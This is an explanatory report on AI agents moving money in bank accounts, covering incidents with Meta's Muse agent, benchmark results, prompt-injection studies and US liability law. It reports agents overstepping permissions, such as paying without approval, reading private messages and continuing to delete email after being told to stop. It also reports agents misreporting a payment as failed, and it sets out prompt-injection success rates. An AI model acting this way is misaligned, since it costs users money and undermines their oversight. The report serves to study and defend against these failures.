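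One employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it told him he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never shared a bank account with Muse and was afraid the balances belonged to someone else. Meta attributed many such messages to hallucination, meaning the model had made them up, and told Paul it had already dealt with them. Ma describes the messages as confirmed hallucinations, but that explanation comes from Meta, and Paul could not establish whether the balances were real, and so whether Muse had leaked a stranger's finances.

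Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted app she didn't remember letting it read. Paul reproduced the access with Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit. Muse could read Signal messages on an Android phone and a Mac, but not on an iPhone. The testers had asked it to read the messages, so their tests didn't show whether it often does so unasked. Meta says users grant these permissions themselves.

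Constantin (2026), in *An extreme privacy violation*, reports a single case in which an employee accused Muse of booking a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. She does not give the price or say whether the employee got the money back.

A journalist at The Information had a similar problem with a hotel, which he described in *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written summary, Muse reported that his payment had failed when his card had been charged. Muse had also made two reservations for the same stay. Hotel staff canceled one, which saved him about $408.

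In late September, Meta's AI agent Muse agreed a price with a Facebook Marketplace buyer for a keyboard that Matt Robb of Toronto was selling, gave out his address and arranged a pickup while he was away (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Robb had turned on automatic replies but expected Muse to ask him again before anyone visited. He lost no money, but a bank customer who tells an agent to "handle my bills" could be surprised in the same way.

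These reports describe agents spending money twice, reading a permission too broadly and giving false information about a payment, but none describes an agent emptying a bank account. An approved agent could do any of these three things too.

### Simulated banking work

Tests have the advantage of a known number of attempts. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested AI agents in two simulated banks on 50 tasks that bank staff might do, such as paying off a loan or reconciling refunds. Four recent models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7) tried each task eight times and met every requirement in 658 of 1,600 attempts, or 41%. The best result was Sol's 55% on tasks where the agent got no further instructions along the way.

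Most of these tasks are much harder than paying an electricity bill, so the 59% failure rate is a poor guide to how often a household's agent would fail. The kinds of mistake the agents made are more informative. In one task, they had to credit a customer for returned goods and charge the processing fees. They charged the fees twice in 27 of 32 attempts, usually leaving the customer $344.20 short. In another, Opus paid two suppliers a total of $21,320 more than authorized in five of its eight attempts.

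Rupawalla also checked nine tasks in which the agent needed approval before it moved money. The agents made the transaction in 255 attempts and broke the approval rule in 41 of them (16%), none of which involved Grok. In 31 cases the agent had no approval, in five it exceeded the approved amount, and in five it paid about $20 too little. In one attempt, Gemini transferred $51,800 with approval for only $43,650, even though it had seen that its revised request was still pending.

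In these tasks, the agents were supposed to wait for approval, but the simulated bank let them act without it. Password access has the same weakness, because the bank's website will accept a payment whether or not the agent asked first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a real case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her email and continued after she told it to stop.

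A bank that held each payment until it received a matching approval would have blocked all 41 of those transactions. I know of no better evidence that controlled access would prevent some losses, although Rupawalla wasn't comparing passwords with tokens.

A bank checking transactions one at a time, however, would probably have let the duplicate fees through, because both the reduced credit and the separate charge were the kind of transaction the agent was meant to make.

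These results warrant some caution because AI models helped write the tasks, Grok played the bank employee in the longer ones, and Sol did much of the grading. When Opus graded the same attempts, its verdict on whether the agent had completed the whole task matched Sol's about 98% of the time. Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet do financial work unsupervised.

Shopping tests suggest that the choice of model strongly affects whether an agent holds back from a purchase. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) measured how often agents held back from buying clothes or hotel rooms when they had little reason to go ahead, for instance because the price looked wrong or the sale was final. With cautious instructions, every model held back almost every time. With the most permissive instructions, the overall score for holding back fell from about 1.0 to 0.6. GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models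 still nearly always held back, while the "mini" models almost never did. If an agent's maker switched to a cheaper model after a bank had vetted the agent, the agent could therefore become much more likely to buy.

### How often prompt injection works

Published success rates for prompt injection run from below 1% to above 90%, mostly because researchers test such different attacks.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web agents on 1,024 tasks. Attacks that didn't change in response to the agent succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text and make up to 64 attempts, the rate rose to 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five. A criminal sending forged bills to strangers would rarely have such favorable conditions, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to the likely rate.

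The same study separated attacks that made the agent give a wrong answer from attacks that made it change something, such as an account setting. Only the second kind can move money directly. Those attacks succeeded 8% of the time against Sonnet 5, 29% against GPT-5.5 and 84% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a strong argument for vetting, since a bank that admits any agent with the right password can't control which model the customer uses. But vetting has limits, because 28% of the tasks were vulnerable with every one of the seven agents.

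*On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared attacks that have fixed targets with "near-target" attacks, which steer the agent towards something close to what the user asked for and are harder for a bank to catch. A banking example might be paying the right company the wrong amount. The researchers used two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and counted only runs in which the agent reached the planted text.

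| Model | Fixed target | Near target, incorrect action | Near target, harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.6% | 9.6% | 2.2% |

*On Task, Off Track* reports these success rates for a single attempt on AgentDojo. With three attempts, the success rate for incorrect actions rose to 7.5% against Opus 5 and 32.4% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta-SecAlign, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection, did worse on incorrect actions than Opus 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash. So a defense built into the model helps less than one might expect, at least against this kind of attack.

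*INFUSE* (2026) found that about 20% of attacks on undefended agents succeeded according to an AI judge, and 15% according to an automatic check. But some of the models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini, are old and small, so the average probably overstates the risk from a current agent. The attacks also made agents worse at their ordinary tasks. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on those tasks fell from 77.5% to 62.6%, according to the AI judge.

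Even a 1% success rate matters when an attack costs almost nothing to send. If 100,000 agents read a criminal's forged bill and 1% obey it, he has 1,000 victims. If those agents have passwords and each bank caps transfers at $3,000 a day, he could take up to $3 million on the first day. Tokens capped at $250 a month would limit him to $250,000 that month. If the tokens also allowed payments only to companies the customer had named, he would get nothing directly.

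A signed mandate is weaker protection, since *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) found that prompt injection can produce a validly signed mandate that doesn't match what the customer wanted.

### Do people catch bad requests?

Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Yan tested how well approval works by asking 113 US adults, none of them in the software industry, to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the person had asked for, including reading recent bank transactions, adding $12 travel insurance and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

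Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of the seven extra actions. A second group saw fewer requests because a model reviewed the actions first. The model flagged all seven extra actions, but participants in this group approved 46% of them.

One of the seven was a harmless call to the airport, which nearly everyone allowed. Without it, the approval rates fall to 32% and 40%. Among people who approved every action, 35% let the assistant read their bank transactions and 32% let it buy the lounge pass.

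A third group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group did worst, blocking only 40% of the extra actions, compared with 60% for those asked to approve every action. People chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they saw. Yan added some later recruits only to this group, so assignment wasn't fully random. Participants in all three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

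Approving an extra action isn't always a mistake, since some people would want the travel insurance. Participants also had no real money at stake, which may have made them careless. On the other hand, they had at most 18 requests to read in about 11 minutes, so consent fatigue had little time to develop.

An approval prompt is therefore worth having, but a bank shouldn't count on it to stop a theft. It makes more sense to use prompts sparingly, for a new payee or an unusual amount, and rely on fixed limits for other payments.

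### Matching the failures to safeguards

Most of the failures above have a safeguard that would limit the damage, and most of the safeguards leave something out.

| Failure | Safeguard at the bank | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys a forged bill and pays a thief | Payments only to payees the customer has named | A forged bill could still change the amount sent to a real payee |
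| It pays far too much | A cap on each payment and each month | Errors below the cap |
| It pays before getting approval | The bank holds the payment until the customer approves | The customer approves without checking |
| It pays twice | A reference number for each payment, plus the monthly cap | A second request with a new number, if the total stays under the cap |
| It misunderstands what the customer wants | An approval screen showing the payee and amount | The payment looks reasonable, so the customer doesn't notice |
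| It gives the customer a false balance or payment status | A message from the bank's own app | The customer believes the agent and doesn't look |
| It reads private material on the customer's device | None, because the bank doesn't control the device | Everything on the device that the agent can open |

The first three safeguards are hard to provide with a password and most reliable when the bank itself enforces them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A bank that checked each payment against the current limit would refuse to pay.

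Another AI model can also make mistakes when it enforces a customer's rules. Yan built software in which a model sorted an agent's tools into categories, such as spending or deleting, so that the rules could apply to them. In a simulation, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. A bank's payment interface doesn't need a model to work out whether a request would spend money.

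Misunderstandings are the hardest errors to prevent. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, a customer wanted to keep some of the money from a truck sale for payroll but hadn't said how much. One agent noticed that the figure was missing, put all $10,105.91 in the operating account anyway and offered to change it later. The only reviewer, a simulated bank employee, told the agent to leave the transfer in place without asking the customer, who had wanted to keep only $6,000. No cap or payee list would have caught this mistake.

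Read-only agents can also cause losses. If an agent invents a balance, as Muse may have done, a customer could spend money she doesn't have and pay an overdraft fee. The October blocks leave that risk in place at the US banks that still allow read access.

### Do the blocks push customers towards less visible tools?

Someone whose usual agent stops working might install one that is harder for the bank to detect. FDX's July recap partly supports this concern, since traffic from open-source tools was rising while some big AI providers' agents refused to log in to banks.

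But the banks announced their blocks three months later, so the blocks can't have caused that rise. The AI providers' refusals might have caused it by leading people to look for other tools, or more people may have been trying agents. FDX gives no figures that would distinguish between these two explanations.

It is also unclear how many agents get past the blocks. Some of the access that Mills's sources described may have happened before the blocks, so her story doesn't prove that they were failing. She published it nine days after JPMorgan's announcement but doesn't give dates for the access, and her sources described worries about agents as the reason several banks had restricted them. Bank of America's late-October email asking customers not to share passwords suggests that the bank thought some customers were still sharing them.

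A block also does more harm than good only if a fairly large share of customers switch to riskier tools. Suppose 1,000 customers use a well-known agent with their passwords, and the bank blocks it. If 900 give up and 100 switch to an open-source tool that the bank can't detect, total losses rise only if the new tool is more than ten times as likely as the old one to lose a customer's money. If 500 switch, losses rise if it is more than twice as likely. Nobody has published the share who switch. It is probably lower where the bank offers a good alternative, which most US banks don't yet do for payments.

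### What the banks could publish

Banks already hold much of the data that would settle this. They could report how many payments were made, how many customers disputed them, and how much money was lost after refunds, with separate figures for payments made by customers themselves, by agents with passwords and by agents with tokens. They could also separate honest errors from fraud, although for some payments they would need the agent maker's records.

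Agents that log in with customers' passwords are the hardest to count because banks don't detect all of them. A bank could estimate the total by asking volunteers to use agents on their own accounts and seeing how many its software catches. If it caught 60 out of 100 and blocked 600 agents in the same month, it probably missed about 400 others. Monthly estimates from before and after October would show whether customers had moved to less visible tools. The volunteers would need to use a realistic mix of agents, since a test using only Muse would show little about how well the software detects open-source ones.

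Comparing losses would take longer. Customers who choose an approved agent may already be more careful, so a low loss rate wouldn't prove that the channel made them safer. A bank could partly address this by randomly assigning customers in a pilot to different limits. For example, it could restrict all the agents to named payees and require some customers to approve each payment as well.

Such a pilot would have to be large, because disputed payments are rare. If one in 10,000 payments went wrong under one set of limits and two in 10,000 under the other, the bank would need about 235,000 payments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 5,000 customers in each group making five payments a month, that would take a little over nine months. Ten banks running the same pilot could together collect that many payments in about a month.

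## Who pays when an agent moves money wrongly

If a thief steals a customer's password and empties her checking account, US law makes the bank refund most of the money. If she gives the password to a nephew who takes more than she allowed, she usually bears the loss. Both results come from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Congress passed in 1978. Neither the act nor Regulation E, the rule that implements it, mentions AI agents, so a dispute may depend on whether an agent is more like the nephew or the thief.

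In October and November, several large banks changed their customer agreements to treat an AI agent in every case like a person the customer has allowed to use the account. The banks are probably right about an agent's ordinary mistakes, but their position is harder to defend when a criminal has taken control of the agent or stolen the password from it.

### What counts as an unauthorized transfer

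Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer initiated it without "actual authority" and the customer got no benefit from it. BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a copy of the rule with its official interpretations, lists three exceptions. Two cover fraud by the customer and transfers the bank initiated. The exception relevant to agents covers transfers by a person to whom the customer "furnished the access device".

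The CFPB's text of the rule defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access that a customer can use to start a transfer. A banking password fits that definition, and the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) gives a username and password as an example.

The exception lasts until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Suppose she lends her nephew a debit card to withdraw $40 and he takes $400. She is liable for all $400, because the official interpretation makes a customer fully liable when someone she gave access to exceeds his authority. If she calls the bank that evening to end his access and he takes another $400 the next day, the second withdrawal is unauthorized. The interpretation gives family members and co-workers as examples and doesn't mention AI agents, as 송 (2026) points out in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객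 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

A customer who is tricked into handing over her password keeps her protection. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) noted that the rule's wording might suggest otherwise, since she did give the thief the password, but that the official interpretation protects her. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a customer deceived in this way has not "furnished" an access device. She is therefore protected if she types her password into a fake copy of Muse, but may not be if she types it into the real one.

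### How much a customer can lose

For an unauthorized transfer, the customer's share depends on how quickly she tells the bank:

- If she reports within two business days of learning that her card or password was lost or stolen, she can lose at most $50.
- If she reports later than that, she can lose up to $500.
- If an unauthorized transfer appears on a statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days of the bank sending that statement, there is no limit on what she can lose to further transfers between the end of the 60 days and her report.

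Suppose a thief takes $300 from a customer's account on a Monday, and she learns the same day that he has her password. If she tells the bank by Wednesday, she loses $50 and the bank refunds $250. If the thief takes another $900 on Friday and she doesn't tell the bank until Saturday, she loses $500 of the $1,200, provided the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented Friday's transfer.

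The unlimited tier covers only money taken after the 60 days have run out. If a thief takes $1,800 in January and another $1,800 after that deadline, a customer who reports only after the second theft could lose up to $500 of the first amount and all of the second.

A customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Under the official interpretations, they apply even if she wrote her PIN on her debit card. Before the bank can charge her anything, it must also have told her about her liability, whom to notify and which days count as business days, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

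The act also puts the burden of proof on the bank if she and the bank disagree about whether a transfer was authorized. No agreement may waive her rights under the act, although an agreement may give her more protection.

The burden of proof may help a customer less than it seems to in a dispute over an agent, because a customer who truthfully tells the bank "I gave Muse my password, and it sent too much" gives the bank most of the evidence it needs to use the exception.

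None of this covers business accounts. A bakery whose agent overpays a flour supplier has to rely mainly on its contract with the bank and on state law.

### Is an AI agent a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organization, according to the text reproduced by Lexaris, a legal database. An AI agent is neither, which seems to favor the customer. The exception applies only when she gave access to a person, so it would not apply to software, and the bank would have to pay.

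But the definition of an unauthorized transfer also requires that a *person* other than the customer initiated it. If the agent isn't a person, the bank can reply that the customer made the transfer herself with a tool, much as she would with automatic bill payment. The transfer would then not be unauthorized, and the bank wouldn't need the exception. A customer could therefore lose her case by persuading a court that software isn't a person.

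The company that operates the agent is an organization, so it counts as a person under the rule. A customer who types her password into Muse has arguably furnished it to Meta, which would put Meta in the nephew's position. This is probably the most natural reading for an agent that runs on its maker's servers. If she runs an open-source agent on her own laptop, no other company has her password, and the argument that she made the transfer herself is stronger.

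For an ordinary mistake, the consumer probably bears the loss either way. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper by the retail banks' trade group, warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' errors, but calls the exception's application to AI agents "unclear, at best". The association's members would benefit if the exception clearly applied, so its doubts carry some weight.

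### Could the agent's operator owe the refund?

Regulation E can cover payment apps as well as banks. According to the CFPB, a company also counts as a financial institution under the rule if it issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers.

A related provision, section 1005.14, is aimed at companies that move money from accounts they don't hold. The Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Reg E FAQs* uses a person-to-person payment app as an example. If the app's company issues its own login and has no agreement with the customer's bank about the transfers, the company has the duties and liability under Regulation E.

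That description could fit an agent that has its own login and pays bills through a bank's website without the bank's agreement. The operator might then have to investigate errors, which under Regulation E include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorized ones. If a customer asks the agent to send $180 and it sends $1,800, that looks like an incorrect transfer by the operator, even if the bank followed the instructions it received. An operator would probably reply that the customer's bank password, not her Muse login, gave access to the account. Nobody appears to have tested the argument on an AI agent.

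Without such a duty, the customer would have to rely on general law. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium on AI agents thought the customer might have a product liability claim against the operator, but doubted that many people would pursue small losses. A lawyer could cost more than the money at stake, and most online services require arbitration and forbid customers to sue as a group. Participants also debated whether the law of agency, which requires a human agent to be loyal and careful, applies to software.

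### When a criminal controls the agent

Prompt injection is harder to classify than a mistake, partly because it covers two rather different situations.

An agent told to pay a plumber might find a forged invoice and pay the account number on it. A human bookkeeper could fall for the same invoice, and the payment would still be authorized, because the bookkeeper had the authority to pay the plumber and meant to. Under Regulation E, banks generally don't have to refund people who were tricked into sending money themselves, although Britain requires refunds in many such cases.

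In the other, an agent comparing hotels follows hidden instructions on a web page and sends $1,800 to a stranger. The customer never asked for any payment. She can argue that the criminal who wrote the instructions initiated the transfer through her agent, and that she never gave him access. The bank can argue that the agent sent the payment, that she gave the agent her password, and that the official interpretation makes her liable when someone she gave access to does more than she authorized.

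The customer seems to have the better argument about the hotel. Under the official interpretations, a withdrawal can be unauthorized even if the customer makes it, as when a robber forces them to. But hidden text isn't force, and a court could decide that a customer who chose an easily fooled agent accepted that risk.

A leaked password is a much clearer case. If a criminal steals it from the agent's maker and logs in himself, he is a person acting without authority, and the customer never gave him the password. Regulation E should limit her loss just as it would if he had stolen the password from her.

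### What the banks' new terms say

Wells Fargo made no specific statement about blocking agents in October, but its terms, which took effect on 24 November, are some of the most detailed. The bank told customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that requests made through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself is firmer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a new Section 15 under which an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you".

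The same section makes customers responsible for keeping an agent within its authority, and Wells Fargo doesn't promise to "monitor, screen, or review" what agents do. This includes cases where someone has manipulated the agent's inputs. The bank can also require customers to register their agents. These terms are "subject to applicable law or regulation", a condition that may decide many disputes.

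Wells Fargo's May agreement already made customers responsible for transactions by the people they appoint as delegates, including "those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it. The bank has treated agents in much the same way, although an agent using the customer's password lacks the separate login a delegate has, with limits that Wells Fargo can enforce.

A Wells Fargo customer who stops using an agent must revoke its permission in good time, keep evidence that she did so, and show it to the bank on request. Wells Fargo appears to be the first bank to link liability to proof of revocation, according to American Banker, cited by Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*. A spokesperson explained that customers can revoke permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer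 could prove she had told the agent to stop but it carried on.

송 reports that a new Section H in Citi's terms treats everything an agent does with a customer's login as authorized by the customer. This includes anything done by someone else who gets the login because the agent shared or leaked it. Citi also has no duty to check an agent's actions against the customer's instructions. The terms include an exception where the law provides otherwise, and according to Colliander, they don't apply to Citi's own AI agents.

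*Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) presents the change as a caution. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, says banks are telling customers they are on their own if an agent is hacked or makes a mistake, which is closer to the terms 송 quotes. But the law may well treat a hack and a mistake differently.

JPMorgan changed its terms on 27 October, two weeks after announcing its block. Colliander reports that the new terms forbid third parties to log in with a customer's credentials. A customer who gives an outside AI access anyway bears all the risks and losses, as far as the law allows, even when the agent does something nobody intended. Wells Fargo's terms, by contrast, allow for some agent access and reserve the right to block it.

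PNC, the eighth-largest US bank, changed its terms on 18 November, and Citizens emailed its customers the same week that they are responsible for whatever an AI assistant does. 송 repeats TechRadar's description of both banks as following Citi. Bank of America's reported change was also an email, its October warning against sharing passwords. An email can discourage customers from using agents, but it isn't obviously part of their contract.

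### Can these terms override the law?

A bank can't remove a protection in Regulation E by contract. In 2021, the CFPB addressed a nearly identical situation in its FAQs, writing that a bank can't rely on a term that waives the regulation's liability limits if a customer shares her account information with a third party. The CFPB accepted in the same answer that a customer may sometimes have given the third party actual authority. If she did, the transfer was authorized and the limits don't protect her.

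The banks' best defense is that their terms mostly repeat Regulation E. If a customer gives an agent her password and it overpays a bill, the regulation probably leaves her with the loss already, so a contract that does the same doesn't reduce her protection.

General agency law also offers the banks some support. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) treats an AI agent's programming and instructions as its actual authority, so a customer who asks an agent to book a hotel room is bound by the booking. If the agent oversteps, she may still be bound by "apparent authority" if she made it look to others as if the agent had permission. A bank that receives the correct password could argue that the customer had given it that impression.

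Under Regulation E, whether a transfer was authorized depends on actual authority. Regulation Z, the equivalent rule for credit cards, refers to "actual, implied, or apparent authority", so the difference in wording is probably significant. To hold a customer liable for a transfer she never authorized, a bank must rely on the exception for people she gave access to, and it is uncertain whether that exception covers an agent.

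The banks try to avoid that uncertainty with terms that declare in advance that everything the agent does is authorized. 송, drawing on the site Startup Fortune, explains that a transfer the contract defines as authorized falls outside Regulation E before the dispute begins. If that worked, a bank could also write that anyone who knows a customer's PIN acts with her permission, and the ban on waivers would have little effect. A court would more likely look at what the customer allowed.

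Citi's clause on leaked logins therefore looks the most vulnerable, at least for household accounts. It treats a criminal's use of a stolen password as the customer's own act, which is nearly the opposite of what Regulation E does. Citi's exception for applicable law may keep the clause legal, but the clause would then have no effect in the cases where customers would most want a refund.

Wells Fargo's demand for proof of revocation is also hard to reconcile with a statute that puts the burden of proof on the bank. Wells Fargo can reasonably ask a customer what evidence she has, but refusing a refund only because she has no screenshot would be harder to defend.

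According to Colliander, neither courts nor regulators have decided whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer gave access to. In Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, financial services lawyers expected agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. An answer could take a while, because Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to arbitration and waives class actions, and an arbitrator's decision doesn't bind courts in other cases. But the Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires a bank that loses in court to pay the customer's legal fees, so even an $1,800 case is worth a lawyer's time.

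Terms can also affect who pays even if no court considers them, because a customer who reads that using an agent is "AT YOUR OWN RISK" may never ask for the refund she was entitled to.

### Three payments that go wrong

Suppose a customer has a household account at Wells Fargo and has given her password to an agent that runs on its maker's servers. She reports each problem the day after it happens.

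**The agent sends $1,800 instead of $180.** The customer told it to pay her electricity bill, and it added a zero. Under Regulation E, she probably bears the $1,620 overpayment, because she gave the agent access and it exceeded its authority. She also benefits from the transfer, because the extra money becomes a credit with the electricity company that would cover nine more bills of $180. The Wells Fargo terms have the same result. Her best chance of getting the money back is to ask the electricity company. The agent's operator might owe her something for an overdraft or other costs.

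**Planted text makes a customer's agent send $1,800 from her Wells Fargo account to a thief.** If a court decides that the thief initiated the transfer, it is unauthorized, so she loses at most $50 and Wells Fargo has to refund at least $1,750. If the court decides that the agent initiated it and exceeded its authority, she loses all $1,800. Wells Fargo's terms put the whole loss on her, but only if the law allows it, so they don't settle who pays.

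**The agent pays after she has revoked its permission.** She quit her gym and told the agent to stop paying it, but the agent sends the gym another $180. If she had also told Wells Fargo before the payment, it is unauthorized and the bank has to refund at least $130. If she had only pressed "disconnect" in the agent's app, the exception still applies and she probably loses the $180 unless the gym returns it. The Wells Fargo terms also hold her responsible until the bank hears from her, and differ from the rule mainly if she called the bank but can't prove it.

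| What happened | Likely result under Regulation E | Wells Fargo's terms | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends $1,800 instead of $180 to the electricity company | Customer bears the $1,620 overpayment | Customer bears it | Whether the operator owes her for an incorrect transfer |
| Sends $1,800 to a thief because of planted text | Either the customer loses at most $50 or she loses $1,800 | Customer loses $1,800, if the law allows | Who initiated the transfer |
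| Sends $180 after she told the bank to stop it | Customer loses at most $50 | Bank may ask for proof that she revoked permission | Whether missing proof can defeat her claim |
| Sends $180 after she told only the agent | Customer loses $180 | Customer loses $180 | Whether the operator has to repay her |

If she ran the agent on her own laptop, the first result would be the same, but her case against the bank over the planted text would probably be harder. She would also have no operator to pursue.

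### Sharing the losses under controlled access

PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to take direct responsibility when their agents mishandle a payment, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). He compared technology companies handling people's money to children with a new toy. PNC had just told its customers that they were responsible, so he has an interest in someone other than the bank paying. He still has a point, because only the developer, not the bank or the customer, can make the agent better at reading a bill.

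The Consumer Bankers Association suggests private network rules that would bind developers, merchants and banks, since it doesn't expect Congress or regulators to act soon. Card networks already work this way. They waive the $50 that federal law lets a bank charge for an unauthorized card payment, and they cover the cost with fees from merchants. Rules like these can divide a loss among companies however the companies agree. They can also give customers more protection than the law does, but not less.

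Under controlled access, it would make sense for each loss to fall on whoever could most easily have prevented it. The bank would pay if it let through a payment above the token's limit, to a payee the customer hadn't named, or after she had revoked the token. The operator would pay if the agent stayed within those limits but departed from her instructions, even if planted text caused the error. The customer would bear the loss from a payment she had approved after seeing the correct payee and amount. If either company was at fault, the bank would refund her first and then collect whatever the operator owed, so she wouldn't have to work out which one was responsible.

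Most of the losses in the three cases would then disappear. A token that only allows payments of up to $250 a month to one electricity company would block both the $1,800 overpayment and the transfer to the thief. If the customer revoked the token in the bank's app, the bank would know at once, so there would be no dispute over screenshots. The operator would be left with smaller errors, such as an agent sending $240 instead of $180.

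Those smaller problems might be cheap to insure. Suppose an operator has a million customers whose agents each make five payments a month, and one payment in 10,000 goes wrong and costs $180. The operator would pay out $1.08 million a year, or about $1.08 per customer. This error rate is made up because nobody has published a real one. But even if losses were ten times higher, a modest subscription fee could cover them.

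An attack that hits many customers at once would be much harder for the operator to absorb. If planted text fooled the agents of 1% of those customers on the same day and each lost $1,800, the operator would owe $18 million. A $250 cap would reduce that to $2.5 million. A bank therefore has good reason to set low limits for a small operator, or to require insurance, before it accepts the operator's promise to pay.

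The association also worries about the number of disputes, because banks built their systems to handle complaints about one payment at a time. If a faulty update makes an agent pay 50,000 bills twice, the operator could send the banks a list and refund everyone, which would be much quicker than waiting for each customer to notice.

The contract between the bank and the operator would need to state who is liable, because section 1005.14 of Regulation E applies only to a company that has no agreement with the customer's bank about access to the account. An operator that gets in with passwords today might therefore be liable under that section, and could end that liability by signing up for controlled access. Unless the new agreement restored it, the approved operator could owe customers less than it did when it was unapproved.

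## Whether banks may lawfully refuse a customer's agent

An operator can sign up for controlled access only if the bank agrees. US customers have a disputed right to have their account data sent to a company they choose, but they have no comparable federal right for payments. A bank that won't let Muse pay a bill is therefore in a much stronger legal position than one that won't let it see a balance.

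### Who counts as a customer's "representative"

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires a bank to give a consumer the information it holds about her account when she asks for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* explains that this duty is subject to the CFPB's rules, so a customer's rights in practice depend heavily on those rules.

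The argument for outside agents starts from the act's definition of a consumer as "an individual or an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". If Meta is the customer's representative when Muse requests her balance, the bank must give Meta the data, just as it must give it to her.

In that definition, "agent" has its legal meaning of a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, loyally and under their control. An AI agent doesn't qualify, because software can't agree to anything. In its April brief, FDX described the legal status of AI agents as unresolved. If a customer runs an open-source agent on her own laptop, the simplest view is that she is requesting the data herself, using the agent as a tool. She has a right to the data, but the bank may be able to satisfy that right by letting her download her transactions from its website.

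When a company runs the agent or collects the data for it, the argument is about the word "representative". Agents and trustees both owe loyalty to the person they act for. Supporters of a narrow reading think a representative must too, as a guardian does, which would exclude most data aggregators and AI companies. Supporters of a broad reading reply that Congress listed "representative" in addition to "agent" and "trustee", so it must have meant the word to add something. In ordinary English, a company that a customer authorizes to collect her records could well be her representative.

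Both readings are plausible, and the CFPB can't settle the matter alone. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

An AI company could strengthen its case by promising in its contract to act in the customer's interest. That would also answer Hedges's complaint that these agents don't work for the consumer. But a company that took a secret commission for recommending a mortgage would have trouble claiming to represent the customer loyally.

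### What the 2024 rule would require

The CFPB adopted the broad reading in a rule it finalized in October 2024. A third party could collect a customer's data if it told her what it wanted and why, got her signed consent, and promised to take only what it reasonably needed for the service she requested. Her permission would last at most a year, and then the company would have to ask again. An AI assistant that renewed that permission for her every year, as in FDX's example, would seem to defeat the purpose of the limit.

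The rule covers checking accounts, savings accounts and credit cards, and it exempts the smallest banks. A bank would have to supply the balance, at least two years of transactions, the account's terms and any upcoming bills through a dedicated interface. It could not let third parties use the customer's password on that interface. So even in full force, the rule would not create a right to the password logins that JPMorgan's block targets.

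It also covers information but not instructions. If a customer's agent asked for her balance and then tried to pay her $180 electricity bill, the bank would have to provide the balance but could refuse to make the payment.

An agent could partly get around this by using the account and routing numbers in the data, which a company needs to collect an electronic payment, although the bank may substitute a token for the real account number. The agent could pass those numbers to the electricity company, which would then collect the $180, much as it does when a customer types them into its website. This works for a company that bills the customer, but it wouldn't let an agent order the bank to move $6,000 to a savings account elsewhere.

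Since 2018, banks in the European Union have had a duty to accept payment orders that a licensed company sends with the customer's consent. A bank may deny the company access only for objective reasons related to unauthorized or fraudulent use. The US rule contains no equivalent duty.

### Refusing an agent on security grounds

The 2024 rule lets a bank refuse a third party for security reasons, but the bank must point to a specific risk it knows about and treat similar companies alike. The bank can also refuse a company that doesn't show that its data security is adequate.

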